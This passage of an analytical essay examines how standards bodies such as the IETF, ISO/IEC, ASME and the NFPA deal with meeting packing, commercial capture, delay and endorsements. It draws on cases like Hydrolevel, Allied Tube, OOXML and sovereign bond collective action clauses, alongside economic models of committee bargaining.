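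An IETF chair faced with the same 19 to eight split would ask what the eight objected to. If one of them had found a security flaw that nobody could answer, there would be no rough consensus, even at 26 to one. If the group had properly considered and answered every objection, it could go ahead even if the eight still disagreed. Resnick argues that five people for and a hundred against might still be rough consensus, for instance when the hundred are newcomers who add no argument the group hasn't already answered.

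This is a good defence against packing, but it gives the chair a lot of power. Someone has to decide whether an answer to an objection is adequate, and people who have worked on a draft for two years may be too easily satisfied with their own replies. An objector can appeal within the IETF, but the people hearing the appeal also have to use their judgement.

### Hydrolevel: a ruling without a vote

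A boiler can explode if it is heated without enough water, so boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets low. By the 1960s, McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982). John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that drafted and interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and others from the company met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME how the code applied to time delays. An ASME employee passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote a reply warning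 that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

Hydrolevel found out the following year and asked for a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee, which confirmed the substance of the earlier answer. Hydrolevel eventually sued under competition law. The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three because its officers had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

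ASME treated the first letter as an unofficial response that the full committee did not have to approve, so balance on the subcommittee would not have prevented it. ASME lacked a rule to keep people with a commercial interest from handling such questions, and it lacked an independent check. Charles Beardsley reported in ASME's own magazine in 1984 that at least five people now had to review an interpretation, up from two. ASME also began publishing its replies, with a statement on them that people could appeal.

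ISO's new rules carry some of the same risks, because they let committees issue quick "clarifications" when users have urgent questions about a published text. Rossi writes that these must explain the existing content without adding or changing requirements, and that committees should share them with ISO's central office. But Hardin's letter damaged Hydrolevel without changing the boiler code, by interpreting it unfavourably when a competitor could use that interpretation.

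### Allied Tube: 230 new members

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities turn into law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in a building. Most conduit was steel. One of its expert panels approved the plastic conduit, but the final decision belonged to the annual meeting, where any member who attended could vote and a simple majority was enough.

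The Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, including its sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on membership and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition.

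The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390, so the proposal would have passed if five of the recruits had stayed at home. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that Allied could not escape liability by presenting its conduct as an attempt to influence lawmakers. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

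The weak point here was the final vote. The panel's members had to know something about wiring, but anyone who paid for a membership and attended the meeting could vote to overrule them. The association later required people to have been members for at least 180 days before voting at the meeting. This prevents a company from recruiting voters after it sees that a proposal threatens its product, although a company that plans ahead can still buy memberships six months early.

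The other bodies' rules would have helped to different degrees. An IETF chair could have ignored 230 people who offered no reasons. ISO's rule against counting unexplained votes would also have excluded them, but the steel group's leaders could easily have given them a technical comment to copy. ANSI's ban on dominance seems to fit the group's conduct well, since it covers influence through "superior leverage, strength, or representation". But the plastic makers would have had to complain, probably after losing the vote.

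### OOXML: the electorate that grew

In 2006 Ecma International, an industry standards body, approved Microsoft's format for office documents, Office Open XML (OOXML), as a standard. Ecma then submitted it to ISO and IEC through a fast-track procedure for existing standards. ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Governments were starting to require open document formats, so both Microsoft and its opponents had a strong commercial interest in the result.

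Some of the packing took place inside countries. More than 20 firms, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee of Sweden's standards institute just before it decided the Swedish position in August 2007, and they helped produce a large majority in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part, which the company called a mistake. The rules allowed firms to join that late, and the institute said it annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once.

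At the international level, eleven countries became participating members of the ISO/IEC joint committee in the run-up to the September ballot. All of them could have voted without joining, so their new status did not affect the quarter test, but it made their votes count in the two-thirds test. Nine of the eleven voted yes, but OOXML still failed both tests. After a meeting to revise the text, countries could change their votes, and the format passed.

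| Ballot | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed |

The new members were less decisive than critics assumed. In March eight of the eleven voted yes, two voted no and one abstained. Without them, 16 of the 22 remaining participating members, or 73 per cent, would still have been in favour. OOXML passed because established members such as Britain, Japan and South Korea changed from no to yes. Whether lobbying or recruitment affected national positions cannot be determined from the international count. Norway's standards body, for example, voted yes although most of its technical committee opposed the format.

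Treating every newcomer as a recruit is also unfair. A country whose ministries kept their files in Microsoft's formats had a stake in the result, and some of the firms that joined national committees would have had to build products around the standard. IBM lobbied hard on the other side. A rule that kept out all late arrivals would also exclude people who hear about a project only when it starts to affect them.

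The new members did harm the committee's other work. The subcommittee responsible for document formats had also attracted countries that cared mainly about OOXML. Martin Bryan, the outgoing head of one of its working groups, complained in late 2007 that about half the subcommittee's members, and two-thirds of the new ones, were ignoring their duty to vote. Several ballots unrelated to OOXML failed as a result.

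When a participating member fails to vote, ISO/IEC now remind it of its obligations and make it an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. This demotes countries that joined for a single ballot, but only after that ballot. A country can still change its status in a committee "at any time", so countries can still do what the eleven did. ISO/IEC also tell national bodies to take account of all relevant interests, but don't set a limit like ANSI's one-third limit.

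The procedure for existing standards has changed more. OOXML went from defeat to approval in seven months after only one revision meeting, which lasted five days and had about 1,000 proposed responses to national comments to consider, far too many to discuss one by one. Since 5 October 2026 an adoption process has replaced the fast track, and its rules would have prevented this. Two-thirds of a committee's participating members who vote must agree to begin an adoption. If the draft fails its enquiry vote, or passes but needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends. The text can then continue only through the ordinary stages, and only if the submitter agreed to this at the start.

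Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval in 2008. The management boards of ISO and IEC decided not to take the appeals further, and the two organisations published the standard that November.

### Equal seats, unequal resources

A balance rule sorts people into groups, so the result depends on how the groups are defined. In the coalition behind ConsensusDocs, contractors and subcontractors together made up two-thirds of the endorsing bodies. Subcontractors could reasonably have claimed a separate category, but the two groups combined would still have had a majority. ANSI forbids developers to invent categories to avoid the balance rules, but this helps only when the motive is clear.

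Outside funding can also make a member's interest category unclear. A university engineer may be classified as "general interest" while a manufacturer pays for their travel. ANSI normally classifies committee members by the business of their employer or sponsor, and requires them to disclose funding that might change their category. The public can get members' names, affiliations and interest categories on request.

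Even an accurate roster shows only how many seats each group has, not how much time its members can spend on the standard. Suppose a safety committee has ten manufacturers, ten users and ten independent experts. Each manufacturer pays an engineer to work on the standard for 400 hours a year, while each user can spare 40 unpaid hours. The two groups have equal votes, but the manufacturers have 4,000 hours to run tests, draft clauses and answer comments, and the users have 400. The nineteenth-century worry about engineers who serve their employers was mostly about bias, but even an honest engineer with ten times as many hours will have far more influence over the text.

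Much of that influence comes before any ballot. ISO/IEC ask whoever proposes a standard to supply a first draft, or at least an outline, and to nominate the project's leader. As with ConsensusDocs 200, whoever writes the first draft starts with an advantage. A country that wants to run a committee's secretariat must show that it has adequate resources, and the secretariat nominates the chair, who judges consensus. The secretariat and chair must both set aside their national positions, but countries without those resources have less chance of nominating the person who decides whether their objections are "sustained".

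A country can also lose its vote because it lacks expertise. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain if they have no expert input on a ballot, and suggest that a participating member that consistently lacks expertise may become an observer. This advice is sensible because an uninformed vote can do damage, but abstentions are not counted, which gives more weight to the countries that can pay for experts. The problem is worse in a young field such as frontier AI, where many of the people who know the products best work for the firms that sell them.

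Standards bodies have tried to make participation cheaper. ANSI prohibits "undue financial barriers" and requires a way to waive or reduce any fee for an appeal. ISO and IEC want face-to-face meetings to offer remote access wherever possible. Remote access may save a consumer group the air fare, but the group still has to find somebody who can read a 200-page draft, understand the test data and write comments within eight weeks.

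## What does consensus cost in time and substance?

A consumer group may struggle to comment on a draft within eight weeks, but a standard can take years to complete. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) cite an average of 87 months, a figure taken from the International Electrotechnical Commission's annual report for 1991.

Committees need some of that time for testing and drafting, and spend much of the rest reaching agreement. Disagreement can delay a text beyond the time the technical work required, dilute it when members agree to leave the disputed point open, or lead one side to leave the talks. Delay does the most harm when others need the text, as firms preparing for the EU's AI Act have found.

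### How commerce slowed the IETF

A committee may be slow because its members disagree or because the problem is hard. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tried to separate these two causes at the IETF, the internet standards body that works by rough consensus. Twenty-one people attended its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to an earlier chapter, *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). Most early members were academic and government researchers. People from private organisations made up about half of the participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001. Many of their employers had products at stake. Microsoft and AOL, for example, sent proposals to the same IETF group while fighting over instant messaging.

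#### Why private gains cause delay

In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors one design. In every round, the members pay the cost of taking part and try to improve their designs. The sponsor of the best design then asks the others to accept it and may offer concessions, such as a cheap patent licence. If anyone refuses, the committee goes on to another round.

Some of this delay is useful, because everyone gains from a better standard and a better design may turn up later. The committee in effect sets a minimum quality and adopts the first design that reaches it. But the firm whose design is adopted also gains privately, perhaps because it avoids redesigning its products. Firms whose designs would lose therefore have a reason to hold out for them even when further waiting is no longer worthwhile for the group.

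The winner could win the losers' agreement with concessions if these were worth as much to the losers as they cost the winner, but they rarely are. Suppose adding a feature would cost the winner £10 but is worth only £4 to a loser. The winner will offer less than it would in cash, and the talks will continue. In the model, delay is excessive only if both winning brings a private gain and concessions lose value in this way.

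#### The comparison

Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first version to last. The average was 490 days for those submitted in 1993, 1,002 for those from 2001, and 703 for those from 2003.

His main measure of conflict, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, was the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations in the year before a draft arrived. A high share suggests that the technology is close to market, so the choice of design affects profits.

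A high share could also go with harder technology or an overworked chair. To allow for this, he used the informational and experimental documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. They come from the same working groups and go through the same review, but firms have little reason to fight over them. His basic equation, leaving out the other controls, was

*days* = *a* + *b* × *share* + *s* × *standard* + *c* × *share* × *standard*

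where *share* is the commercial percentage and *standard* is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document. The number *b* captures whatever slows or speeds up all documents in commercial groups, and *c* is the extra delay for standards alone. He estimated *c* at 7.8 days for each percentage point. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months.

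The size of the effect depends on the comparison:

| What the estimate compares | Extra days per point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Standards with other published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Similar documents within the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| All published documents, allowing for changes of track | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 126 |

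In the main estimate, standards slowed by 4.5 days per point, which accounts for about four and a half of the eight months. The other documents moved faster in more commercial groups (*b* was −3.3), and the remaining delay is time that standards would have saved if they had sped up as those documents did.

#### What else could explain it

Authors might have moved a contested draft to the informational track to escape a dispute, which would hide some of the conflict. Simcoe looked in the first version of each draft for words such as "MUST", which suggest that the authors intended to write a standard. Adjusting for track changes this way raised the estimate to 12.3 days, but with a wide margin of error. The main comparison also leaves out drafts that expired. When he added them in a separate model, commercial participation still had a different effect on standards than on other documents.

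A harder problem is that something other than conflict may slow only the standards in commercial groups. Firms may test a standard more thoroughly when they plan to build products on it, while informational documents don't need such testing. In the data, delay from this useful testing would look the same as delay from conflict.

Other results support the conflict explanation. The effect was largest for applications and for the protocols that carry their data, where firms were launching new products, and less certain for routing, where the basic technology was older. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer relative to other documents. Simcoe suggests these authors had less to bargain with because most worked on only one or two standards and could not offer favours in other committees. But when he compared documents within the same group, the gap fell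 to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. His measure of the authors' patent holdings had no clear effect in the main comparison.

The study gives good evidence that commercial participation slowed agreement at one organisation, but it cannot show whether faster standards would have been better for the internet. Standards that took longer to agree received more citations, perhaps because the longer debate improved them, or because people argue longer about important standards.

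### When waiting is worth it

Sometimes committee members cannot compromise because the standard can include only one of two designs. Farrell and Simcoe describe the result as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give up. Both lose by waiting, since neither benefits from a standard until one concedes.

In their model, two sponsors each know the quality of their own proposal but not of their rival's. The sponsor of a strong proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. The sponsor of a weak one gives up sooner, partly because it would benefit from using a better design. The better proposal therefore wins without anyone on the committee judging the two.

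Suppose one design is worth 8 and the other 6, and each year of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining value. If supporters of the weaker design concede after a year, the committee gets 7.2. Tossing a coin on the first day would have given it 7 on average, so waiting was slightly better. After two years, the better design is worth only about 6.5, which is less than the coin toss average.

The length of the wait depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Farrell and Simcoe define vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the winner's share of the benefit and *L* is the loser's. When the shares are equal, *v* is zero and the weaker side concedes at once. When the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1.

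Suppose each proposal's quality, *q*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Under their formula, a sponsor concedes when the fraction of the standard's original value that remains has fallen to

(1 − *q*²/100)<sup>*v*</sup>.

The sponsor of a 6-point proposal would then hold out until 36 per cent of the value had gone if *v* is 1, and until 59 per cent had gone if *v* is 2. The average value of the chosen standard, after the losses from delay, works out as follows:

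| Winner's share | Wait for a concession | Toss a coin at once | Wait a while, then toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the loser's | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Twice the loser's | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Three times the loser's | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Waiting beats an immediate coin toss when the winner gets twice as much, but not when it gets three times as much. When there is a vested interest, the best of these methods is to wait for a limited time. Early on, waiting removes very weak proposals with little delay. Later it mostly separates two good proposals, which takes the longest even though the choice between them matters least. In the middle row, a neutral party should step in once any proposal worth less than about 3.3 would have dropped out, and in the bottom row that threshold is 2.

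A neutral party can break a deadlock without knowing which proposal is better. It could be a ministry with a deadline, a large customer, or committee members with no stake in either design and enough votes to decide. Independent experts are therefore useful for more than their technical knowledge, because they can settle the matter when neither side wants to concede.

Holding more meetings would do much less to shorten the delay, because the delay comes from the sponsors' willingness to hold out. The International Electrotechnical Commission reported in 1994 that it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 per cent, while the earlier stages of preparation and technical development took about as long as before. Starting before firms have invested in rival designs may help more, although the committee will then know less about what users will need. Rules that limit what a winner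 can charge for its patents may also help more.

In the model, a firm's patience depends only on the quality of its proposal, an assumption that favors the consensus process. A large firm may hold out longer than a small one because it needs the standard less, even if its proposal is worse. Farrell and Simcoe also assume that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard, but a firm that does well without a standard can keep talking indefinitely.

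### Agreeing on less

A committee can also end a deadlock by putting both designs in the standard. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of V.42, a modem standard whose drafters included two competing protocols after reaching an impasse. X.25, a standard for data networks, contained incompatible options to satisfy firms that already had systems in use, so two products could both comply with it and still fail to work together.

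Such a standard can still be useful. Farrell and Simcoe point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) that agreement on part of an interface can make it cheaper to build converters for the rest. Partial agreement may also be better than none. One committee on short-range wireless networking, for example, disbanded after three years because its two factions could not compromise.

In a legal text, a vague word that each side expects a court to read in its favour is the equivalent of an incompatible option. Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, studied two American bodies that write legal texts. The American Law Institute publishes restatements, organised summaries of legal rules that courts often follow. The Uniform Law Commissioners, whom state governors appoint, draft statutes for the states to enact. Together they wrote the Uniform Commercial Code,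 the main American statute on commercial transactions.

Schwartz and Scott analysed the two bodies as private legislatures, whose output depends on their procedures as well as their members' preferences. Lawyers had generally treated the members as disinterested experts. Schwartz and Scott concluded that such a body tends to reject major reform and often produces abstract rules that leave a lot to judges. When it does write a precise rule, it is commonly because a dominant interest group has influenced the process, and the rule usually serves that group. Schwartz later described the alternatives to precise rules as vague ones or "paralysis" in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*.

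The Institute's procedures suggest how this could happen. The full membership spends at most a day and a half a year on any one subject. Suppose sellers want buyers to report defective goods within 14 days, and buyers want 90. Members with no time to study the trade can avoid choosing by writing "within a reasonable time". If only the sellers have sent someone to explain the problem, 14 days may seem sensible to the members.

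Defenders of these bodies can reply that "a reasonable time" may be the better rule. Fish spoils in a day, while a fault in a turbine may take months to appear, and a judge who knows the facts can allow for that. Schwartz and Scott answer that the mix of vague and precise rules depends much more on the bodies' structure than on deliberate choices. But they admit their evidence is mostly "anecdote and impression", drawn from business law. They also make an exception for technical subjects on which people share values and nobody has much to gain or lose.

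Snyder argues in *Private Lawmaking* that privately made law should face the same kinds of questions as public law. Applying those questions fairly can also favour private bodies, since interest groups lobby elected legislatures too. Evidence that such groups influenced a private body does not show that Congress would have written a better rule.

In the German freight terms of 2017, the forwarders' and shippers' associations agreed on exact figures for waiting time and liability, which shows that precision isn't always a sign of capture. Two sides can easily settle on a number of hours or euros between their positions, and a side that gives way on one can ask for more of the other. A vague compromise would also have left the associations' own members, who had to work under the terms, with the disputes.

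### Leaving the talks

Negotiators find it harder to compromise when they disagree about whether a practice should be allowed at all. This happened with Do Not Track, a signal browsers could send to tell sites that the user did not want to be tracked. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group on it in 2011.

The signal was simple, and the main browsers soon offered it, but the group could not agree on what a site that received it had to do. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting records of people's browsing across sites. Advertising companies were more willing to stop using the records to target advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences and detecting fraud. Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that its new browser would send the signal by default.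 Advertisers objected that a default setting did not express the user's choice.

The advertising companies could track people while the talks continued, so they had little reason to concede. In 2013 Jonathan Mayer, a researcher who had argued for strong privacy rules, left the group. The main advertising coalition left soon afterwards. The remaining members kept working for years. Their final specification let each site name the rules it claimed to follow, so the same signal could require different things on different sites. A few large companies, including Twitter, honoured it for a time, but most did not. The consortium closed the group in January 2019 without making the signal a full standard.

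Do Not Track was delayed and weakened, but the advertisers' withdrawal probably did the most damage. The standard needed their cooperation because a browser cannot make a site respect the signal. After the working group failed to settle the matter, California's legislature and regulators required many businesses to treat a later signal, Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell the user's data, and that signal has had more effect there.

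In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, began talks to produce a voluntary code for companies on facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer groups walked out together in June 2015. They said the companies would not even agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without an unknown firm using the technology to identify them.

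The groups had no competing code to offer, unlike the American contractors who stopped endorsing the architects' form. Their main alternative was legislation. Illinois already required companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and a weak national code might have made it harder to persuade other states to follow. If the groups had stayed, they might have won small improvements, but companies could then have presented the code as accepted by privacy advocates.

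The remaining participants finished the code in June 2016. It encouraged companies to disclose their practices and consider privacy risks, but did not require them to get consent before identifying someone. Companies could adopt the code without the privacy groups, so the walkout could not stop it, whereas the advertisers' departure weakened Do Not Track. But the walkout did deprive the code of support from the groups best placed to reassure the public.

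## Do endorsements and broad participation change who accepts a standard?

The facial recognition code went ahead without the privacy groups' approval, and it is hard to say how much that approval would have helped it gain acceptance. When an approved text is widely used, the approval may have persuaded people to use it, or the approving body may have picked a text that people would have used anyway.

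### A friendly certifier or a strict one

A company that wants others to build on its technology can often choose which organisation to ask for approval. Some organisations are close to the companies that bring them technology and approve most of it, while others give more weight to users and reject more. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice.

In their model, the sponsor of a technology first picks a certifier, who studies the technology, learns its true quality, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. They can't see the quality themselves, but they know how sympathetic the certifier is to sponsors and judge the endorsement accordingly.

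Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a form that is easy to put numbers into. A user gains *a* + *b* + *c* from adopting, where *a* is the strength that everyone can see, *b* is the hidden quality, and *c* is any concession by the sponsor, such as a cheap patent licence. The certifier endorses the technology if

*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0,

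where *π* is the sponsor's profit from adoption and *α* is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A certifier with an *α* of zero cares only about users.

Suppose *a* is −2, so users would rather not switch, given the evidence they can see. Hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. The sponsor earns 10 if users adopt, and it offers no concession.

| Weight on the sponsor's profit (*α*) | Lowest hidden quality it endorses | Chance of endorsement | Users' average gain from adopting an endorsed technology | Sponsor's expected profit |
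|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | −6 | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | −8 | 90% | −1 | 0 |

The friendliest certifier is useless to the sponsor because users ignore its endorsements, since the technologies it endorses would, on average, leave them worse off. The strictest certifier easily convinces users but rejects the technology more often than it endorses it. The sponsor does best with the middle certifier, whose endorsement is just convincing enough for users to act on.

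A concession can make up for a certifier's friendliness. If the sponsor cuts its price by 1, users will accept the friendliest certifier's endorsement, and the sponsor can expect 90 per cent of 9, or 8.1. If the technology is visibly weaker, with *a* at −4, and the sponsor makes no concession, users no longer trust the middle certifier. The sponsor then has to find one with a weight of 0.6, which endorses the technology only 60 per cent of the time. Lerner and Tirole therefore expect sponsors of weaker technologies to choose stricter certifiers and make more concessions.

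Chiao and colleagues looked for this pattern in the rules of 59 standards bodies, most of them in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by simple majority, and dating from after 1995. For a second score, they counted the concessions each body required on patent licences and disputes. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest.

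This fits the model, but a simpler explanation is that bodies run by patent owners don't want to license patents for free. The study also measured the bodies' rules, not whether users believed their endorsements. Only about one body in ten required free licences, so the comparison of averages depends on a few organisations.

Users often don't know a certifier's sympathies as well as the model assumes. BIMCO's old labels helped by recording who had negotiated a charter, and builders knew whose side the American contractors' association was on when it endorsed the architects' form. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) shows, in a simple setting, that when users do know a certifier's sympathies, the certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

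Sometimes the identity of the endorser matters more than its judgment. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) gives the example of the USB connector, whose original sponsors included Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft. Their support meant that a great many computers would have the connector, which gave keyboard makers enough reason to use it whether or not the sponsors were impartial.

### Picking winners or making them

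A patent has to list relevant earlier technologies, so the number of later patents that cite a patent is a rough measure of its importance. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, Rysman and Simcoe used these citations to study what standards bodies contribute.

Researchers collected 724 American patents that firms had disclosed as relevant to a proposed standard. The firms had disclosed them to four bodies: ANSI, the IETF, the International Telecommunication Union, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which wrote the Wi-Fi specifications. Even before disclosure, these patents received about twice as many citations as an average patent, so the committees had evidently picked or attracted important technology.

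Rysman and Simcoe compared each patent's citations before and after its disclosure to find out whether the committees also made the technology more important. Because citations rise and fall as a patent ages, they used patents that firms disclosed at other times to estimate what would have happened without the disclosure. Suppose two similar patents date from 1995, and their owners disclose one in 1998 and the other in 2002. The second patent's citations between those years give some idea of how often the first would have been cited without disclosure.

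In the basic estimate, citations to a patent rose by 19 per cent after disclosure. But a committee often knows about a patent before the formal letter arrives, and citations began to rise about two years before disclosure. Leaving out those two years raised the estimate to 47 per cent. In a separate comparison with ordinary patents, selection accounted for about 80 per cent of the difference in citations and disclosure for about 20 per cent.

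The 20 per cent estimate may be too high if committees tend to choose a technology just as its usefulness becomes obvious, since citations would then have risen anyway. There is some reassurance in the fact that citations to the disclosed patents showed no clear upward trend compared with other patents between five and two years before disclosure. However, a sudden rise around the time of disclosure for some other reason would still look like an effect of the committee.

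Citations might also rise because disclosure advertises the patent. Rysman and Simcoe checked this using citations from the patent's own owner, who would already have known about it. These rose by a similar amount, although the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Disclosing a patent doesn't mean that a standard was approved, and the data don't show which proposals succeeded. The basic estimate of the effect was about 33 per cent at the IETF but close to zero at the IEEE. All four bodies are among the most influential in their industries, so a new or obscure one should expect a smaller effect. Approval from a respected committee probably increases the use of a technology, but most of the success of approved technologies comes from the committee's choice of what to approve.

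### Majority voting in government bonds

Until 2003, a standard government bond under New York law let any holder refuse a change to its payment terms. Bonds under English law already commonly had a collective action clause, which lets a majority, usually the holders of 75 per cent of the debt, accept a change that binds the rest. With this clause, a government that can't pay in full can reach a deal without buying off a few holdouts.

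Powerful institutions endorsed collective action clauses for years with almost no effect. In *Collective Action Clauses in Sovereign Bonds*, Häseler (2011) dates the campaign by academics and public officials to 1995 and the first change in market practice to 2003. Officials pressed finance ministers and bankers, and sponsored groups of eminent lawyers to draft wording. Gelpern and Gulati write in *Innovation after the revolution* that even investors who held billions of dollars of English-law bonds with the clauses opposed them in New York.

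#### What moved Mexico

In September 2001 the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, called for an international bankruptcy procedure for governments. Two months later Anne Krueger, the deputy head of the IMF, proposed one. Borrowers disliked the idea, and so did investors, who feared that an institution controlled by rich governments would override their contracts. O'Neill's own deputies preferred collective action clauses, which did not need a treaty or the approval of Congress. O'Neill let both plans continue.

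Investors' associations tried to trade their acceptance of the clauses for an end to the bankruptcy plan. The Treasury hosted a meeting in September 2002, but it failed because the United States would not agree to this trade. One participant recalled Mexico's finance minister, Francisco Gil Díaz, declaring that his country would never use the clauses. But in February 2003, Mexico issued $1 billion of New York-law bonds with such a clause.

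More than two dozen countries followed. By February 2006, almost all new bonds under New York law included the clauses. The share of all outstanding international government bonds with the clauses rose from 40 to 60 per cent in three years. The share started high because it includes English-law bonds, and it rose slowly because old bonds stay in circulation until the government repays or exchanges them.

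For *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, Gelpern and Gulati collected accounts from more than 100 of the roughly 200 people who took part. Most linked the change to the bankruptcy plan, and only three thought it might have happened without that threat. No official from an emerging market claimed to have adopted the clauses because they could change the course of a crisis, and many participants did not know how the clauses would work in one. They had acted for other reasons, such as winning political favour, building a reputation in the market, or showing support for a new way of handling crises.

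Mexico also had a practical reason to go first. Seven creditors' associations had published model clauses that required holders of 85 to 90 per cent of the debt to approve a change. If a weaker country had accepted that text and paid investors extra for it, Mexico might have had to follow that precedent. Mexico chose 75 per cent and left out most of the associations' other proposals. Several countries that began with 85 per cent later moved to 75. The associations' publication may have reassured investors that such clauses were acceptable in principle, but the market adopted a different text.

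People may misremember their own motives, especially when many of them wanted credit for the result. The interviews are more convincing alongside evidence from bonds that used similar clauses but that nobody endorsed as a model. In 1997 Kazakhstan issued New York-law bonds with the same 75 per cent threshold, and Bulgaria, Egypt, Lebanon and Qatar also used majority clauses around then. The London offices of New York law firms had apparently copied the clauses from English-law forms. These bonds attracted little attention in the market.

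Neither a usable text without an endorsement nor years of endorsement without a threat had led to adoption. In 2003 the market had a text, official backing, the threat of an unwelcome alternative and a large borrower willing to go first. One episode can't show which of these were necessary.

Borrowers did not all adopt the same new standard after the change. Gelpern and Gulati report in *Innovation after the revolution* that most borrowers in New York settled on a handful of models, chiefly Mexico's, while smaller borrowers in London kept experimenting with voting rules and creditor committees.

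#### A legal duty, then a better clause

Euro-area governments went further after the Greek debt crisis and made the clauses compulsory in most of their new bonds from January 2013. In *The wonder-clause*, Gelpern and Gulati (2013) question why officials gave the clauses such a central role when European governments could already restructure their contracts and adding the clauses could make this harder. Because the clauses were compulsory, their adoption in these bonds is no evidence that governments thought them useful.

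The weakness of Mexico's clause was that bondholders voted on each bond issue separately. If a government has ten issues of $1 billion each, a fund can block the deal for one issue by buying slightly more than $250 million of it. If the holders of all ten voted together, the fund would need more than $2.5 billion to block the deal. In 2012, holdouts used issue-by-issue voting to block the restructuring of many of Greece's foreign-law bonds.

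The US Treasury brought together officials, lawyers, investors and borrowers to work on a new version. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA) published it in 2014 alongside its new *pari passu* wording, and the IMF's board endorsed both. The new clause allowed a single vote across all the bonds, again with a 75 per cent threshold, if every holder got the same offer. Over the next four years, more than four-fifths of new international government bonds, by value, used the improved clauses.

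This time the creditors' side and the official side backed the same text. ICMA was formed from a merger of two of the associations that had tried to bargain over the clauses in 2002. Its members include banks and investors, so its endorsement gave bond buyers some assurance that the clause was not a trick by borrowers. The IMF's approval offered borrowers reassurance, since they might one day need its help with a restructuring. As with the *pari passu* wording, the litigation against Argentina probably also sped up the change.

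### People outside the room

Most people affected by an environmental or labour standard will never see the text, and may have little to judge it by except who took part. A bond investor, by contrast, can read a contract clause or pay a lawyer to read it.

Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of Civil Society Involvement on Popular Legitimacy of Global Environmental Governance*, ran survey experiments on climate policy that varied what respondents read about the role of civil-society groups. Involving the groups made respondents regard the policy process as more legitimate.

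People care about results as well as participation. In a survey experiment in four countries, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) found that both an organisation's procedures and its performance affected people's belief in its legitimacy (*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*). Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical about procedure in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. In many experiments, some hypothetical and some in real settings, fair procedures made people more likely to accept a decision, but liking the outcome had by far the strongest influence.

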